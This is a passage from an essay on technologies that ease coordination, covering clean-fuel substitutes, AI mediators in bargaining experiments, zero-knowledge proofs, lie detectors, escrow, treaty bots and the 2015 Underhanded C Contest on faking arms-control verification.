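A new fuel can make a coal ban easier to enforce or remove the need for one. Suppose clean fuel costs a household $50 a year more than coal, and one household's smoke does $100 of damage spread across the city. Everyone would gain from a ban, but a household that switches alone loses $50. If the price of clean fuel falls to $10 below that of coal, the city doesn't need a ban. If it falls only to $10 above, the city still needs one, but can enforce it with a fine of $11 instead of $51, and voters may be less likely to remove the mayor who imposes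 it.

*Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technology solves most problems of this kind, as it did in Pittsburgh. Its examples include vaccines, which did more against infectious disease than quarantine, and artificial fertiliser, which replaced the guano that traders had stripped from Peruvian islands. Its best point is that even with perfect cooperation, Pittsburgh would have had to choose between dirty air and too little energy, whereas gas gave it clean air and more energy. Barreca and his co-authors estimate that the national decline in coal heating between 1945 and 1960 prevented about 1,900 deaths in each winter month.

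One commenter pointed out that the essay doesn't justify the word "most", because it lists successes without counting failures. Some of the successes are doubtful. The essay credits kerosene and petroleum with saving the whales, but whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, when people lit their lamps with whale oil. Populations recovered after governments restricted hunting. Plastics replaced ivory in billiard balls long before poachers killed about half of Africa's elephants in the 1980s. The essay concedes that removing lead from petrol took government rules, and another commenter noted that solar panels became cheap after decades of public subsidy. Pittsburgh's pipelines were a government project too.

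A substitute also works only while its supply lasts. *Boom and Bust in Pittsburgh Natural Gas History* (Tarr and Clay, 2015) describes an earlier gas boom that began in the city in 1878. The boom cleared the air for a while, but the smoke came back when the local wells ran low.

Substitutes work when people want heat or light and don't care where it comes from. But when two rivals each want to be stronger than the other, no invention can satisfy both. Gas is therefore a good model for problems of pollution and scarcity, but a poor one for arms races or the race to claim stars.

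### Mediators who hear both sides

Sometimes people would cooperate if they could find or understand each other. The essay *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* describes how the army and the marines had incompatible radios when the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, so an officer who wanted to reach the other force had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg. Better technology solves such problems easily because nobody involved has a reason to hide anything.

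Bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides, because each side hides the price it would accept. The study *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses the sale of a house that is worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Any price in between would suit both, but neither knows the other's figure. If the buyer insists that she can't go above $220,000 and the seller insists that he can't go below $240,000, they may both walk away. An AI mediator could hear each figure in private and propose $230,000. If it found no overlap, it could report only that and delete both figures, so a failed negotiation would reveal very little.

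But if the mediator always splits the difference, the buyer gains by telling it that the house is worth only $227,000 to her. The price then drops to $226,000 if the seller is honest. Suppose each side knows only that the other's figure lies between $200,000 and $300,000, with every value equally likely. In the standard solution to this game, the buyer understates and the seller overstates so much that a sale happens only when the house is worth at least $25,000 more to the buyer than to the seller. The sale in the example would fail, along with about 44 per cent of all worthwhile sales. The failed sales are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only 16 per cent of the possible gains. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator can do better on average in this situation unless someone subsidises the deals or forces people to trade.

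A mediator can help more when a dispute involves several issues, because it can look for trades among them. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested this with 164 role-played disputes over a basketball jersey bought online. A person played the seller and an AI model played an angry buyer, and they argued over a refund, two bad reviews and who should apologise. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each mattered, and could earn a bonus for getting what they had rated highest. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had an AI system built on GPT-5.

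| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance, because with groups this small the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, with the average score for negative emotion falling from 0.24 to 0.18, while human mediators made no significant difference. Another AI model assigned these scores, and it agreed only moderately with human judges. The AI mediator proposed a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. It also seemed to help the two sides gain more in total when they cared about different things, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

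Hale and Gratch warn that trained mediators might do better and that two human disputants might behave differently. The experiment also did not test whether people tell an AI mediator the truth when they could gain by lying, because both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities and the sellers, whose bonuses depended on those priorities, had little reason to misstate them.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that prepares people for mediation. The people it prepared reported gains in trust and confidence broadly similar to those of people prepared by human mediators. The system also guessed what people wanted more accurately, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

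Assadi suggests that AI assistants could also help leaders foresee the consequences of refusing a deal. The German, Russian and Austrian governments might have bargained harder for peace in 1914 if they had understood that they were starting a total war. This seems the most plausible benefit for diplomacy, because a government can use such an assistant without trusting its rival.

### Proofs and lie detectors

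Some facts would help settle a dispute but are dangerous to reveal. The United States might want to prove that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, for example, without showing where its submarines are. A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and an inspector who is colour-blind. You want to convince him that the balls differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. Then he shows them to you and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so twenty correct answers give him strong evidence that the balls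 differ, but he still can't tell which one is red.

Cryptographers can prove statements about computer files and programs without revealing their contents. An AI company might prove that a training run on certain chips stayed within a treaty's limit while keeping its methods secret. That would make inspections easier to accept, and so might keep a treaty based on counting chips workable for longer. However, producing the proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, and the proof doesn't cover chips that nobody declared. It also can't show that the data are accurate, so a government could prove that a sealed file lists twelve submarines at sea even if those submarines didn't exist.

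Leaders also have to convince each other of their intentions, which aren't recorded in any file. A reliable lie detector would let a leader show that he would fight over an island. Even a flawed one could help. If 30 per cent of leaders who say they would fight are bluffing, and the test is wrong one time in five, only about 10 per cent of those who pass would be bluffing, provided that nobody has learned to beat the test. According to Assadi, present techniques are not very reliable, and technology might end up helping liars more.

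A lie detector helps much less with the commitment problem, because a president may sincerely promise to leave a weaker neighbour alone, then change her mind or lose an election.

### Escrow and treaty bots

You can make a promise credible by handing over something valuable that you would lose if you break your word. Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries joining a climate treaty put large sums in escrow instead of promising to pay fines later. For the two contractors, a deposit of just over 2 would work like a fine from the city, since it would leave a firm that cheated with less than 3.

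The deposit would have to be very large between rival states. Take the declining state whose chance of winning a war drops suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3. To keep it from attacking now, its rival would have to promise it about 56 per cent of the disputed benefits in every later period, although after the drop the rival could avoid war by giving it only 20 per cent. The deposit would have to be worth more than the difference, which is over a third of everything in dispute, and be held somewhere the rival couldn't seize it.

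Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it held roughly $300 billion of its reserves in Western countries, whose governments soon froze the money. This is a weak test of whether a deposit can deter war, because Russia had never pledged the money as one and may not have expected to lose it.

A smart contract removes the need for a trusted banker. It is a program that runs on many computers at once and pays out when certain conditions are met, so no single party can stop it. Assadi notes that such escrow services already exist but mostly serve criminals, including ransomware gangs. The program still needs information about whether anyone broke the agreement. It can verify a digital payment by itself, but somebody has to report whether a factory released CFCs, which gives violators a reason to bribe that person.

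Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that two rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Each government could then rely on the robots instead of trusting its rival's future leaders. But the same technology could just as easily make a threat irrevocable, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the robots while helping to build them.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard that could be. The contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves. The organisers designed that year's task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, around an imaginary disarmament treaty. Under the treaty, an inspector measures the radiation from an object that its owner says is a warhead, and a program compares the result with a reference measurement. The inspector sees only whether the two match, which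 protects the warhead's design. Entrants had to write a program that would pass a code review but report a match for a fake, so that a country could get credit for destroying warheads it had kept.

Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson won with a program of only 66 lines, which he published in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). The program could change how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that experts had no agreed way to develop software that both sides could trust.

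A real inspectorate would have more time than the judges and could use stricter programming languages, in which this trick might fail, but the software for a treaty bot would be far longer than 66 lines. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) proposes that inspectors build their equipment from one common set of parts that many people have tested intensively, and describes a prototype based on a small, versatile computer. Such testing should expose more flaws, though any that remained would affect every inspection. AI could also search the code for flaws, but it could help someone hide them too.

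Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will avoid these problems by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's, their behaviour will come from huge tables of numbers that may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

### Would richer people fight less?

Wealth gives people more to steal, but it also makes each extra dollar matter less to them. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, argues from empirical evidence that the second effect is stronger. Suppose a person's well-being is the number of times her income has doubled from bare subsistence, and death counts as zero. She can fight a neighbour, which will either double her income or kill her. If her income is twice subsistence, winning would raise her well-being from 1 to 2, so she gains by fighting if her chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If her income is 32 times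 subsistence, winning would raise her well-being only from 5 to 6, so she would need a chance above 83 per cent.

The argument assumes that whoever decides to fight also bears the risk, but rulers often don't. It also assumes that people fight for things they can have enough of, rather than for security or rank. Europe's great powers went to war in 1914, when they were richer than they had ever been. Assadi adds that our tendency to become satisfied is part of present human psychology, which might change. If competition had shaped digital minds to want ever more resources, getting richer would not make them peaceful, and fast copying could keep each of them poor.

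People might also come to want the same things. Assadi gives three reasons why their moral and political values could converge:

- Many political disputes may really be about facts. A socialist and a conservative might agree on policy if they knew what would reduce poverty, in which case better social science would bring them together.
- If there are moral truths that people can discover, as they discover truths of physics, then later generations may agree on them.
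- Even without such truths, people who thought carefully enough about their own values might reach similar conclusions. This assumes that they would reason in much the same way and that their different starting points would not matter.

The first reason is the easiest to test, though experts with the same data still disagree about many things. The other two depend on unsettled questions in philosophy. People who agree about what is good can also still fight over who gets it, as Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V did over Milan.

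### Who else would use these tools?

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes six tools that AI could make possible fairly soon. It lists them roughly from most to least achievable.

| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people separately and draft a decision they can all live with | People may lie to it or manipulate it |
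| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator | Not yet secure enough for high stakes |
| Cheap arbitration | Settle disputes and release money from escrow | Weighing conflicting evidence, and proving neutrality |
| Background networking | Introduce people who would gain by working together | Has to know what people privately want |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Institutions may resist or falsify records |
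| Confidential monitoring | Check a party's secret data and report only the agreed answers | Needs extremely high reliability |

The two contractors from the first section were a cartel, and a mediator that helped them agree on a price would be helping them overcharge the city. Forethought acknowledges that its tools could also help crime rings and coup plotters. It replies that the benefits are very large, including helping everyone else organise against such groups, and that someone will probably build the tools anyway. It therefore wants careful people to start early and choose the versions that protect more than they threaten, though it is not yet sure which those are.

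Group size supports Forethought's position. Five plotters can easily meet in person, and they include only ten pairs of people who need to trust each other. Ten thousand citizens include about 50 million pairs, so easier coordination helps them far more. Tools that work in the open, such as facilitation of public meetings, are probably safe for this reason.

Secret tools are more worrying. A sealed register could let people promise to join a protest if 5,000 others did, and reveal nothing until enough had signed. This would solve the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to go first. But officers could use the same register to plan a coup without the risk of approaching the wrong colleague. A ruler who could read it would have a list of his enemies, and with a good lie detector he could question his officials every week. Forethought sees a similar dilemma in background networking,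 where keeping data private makes collusion easier but opening them up makes surveillance easier.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a careers guide that draws heavily on Forethought's work, 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. That is a fair reason to expect more good than harm from a tool that everyone can use. It is a weaker reason if only a government or a few companies have the tool, and 80,000 Hours warns that the most powerful actors will get the best technology first unless people work to share it.

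### Which tools have to come first?

A tool can arrive long after the science behind it is established. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Companies will pay for AI that negotiates contracts, but Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly. It also fears that too few people will pay for monitoring, which has high upfront costs and benefits everyone a little.

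A substitute that arrives late can still work if the damage is reversible. Gas reached most of Pittsburgh's homes about 140 years after the first complaints about smoke, and the hills turned green again, but it came too late for the people the smoke had already killed. Growing wealth and converging values might also ease some disputes in the distant future, but nobody can speed them up enough to stop a race that is already under way.

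Escrow has to be in place before one side is far ahead, because a state that no longer fears its rival has no reason to hand over a deposit. Mediators and shared bargaining rules have to be in place before AI systems bind themselves to incompatible demands. Citizens need ways to check on their governments while those governments still depend on their citizens, since a ruler with an army of obedient machines could refuse to open his records.

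Work on verification may need to start earliest, because rivals would want to examine the equipment for years before relying on it for their safety. They would also need it while the activity they wanted to limit was still too large to hide. Governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for seventy years when Åkesson won his $1,000 prize for those 66 lines.
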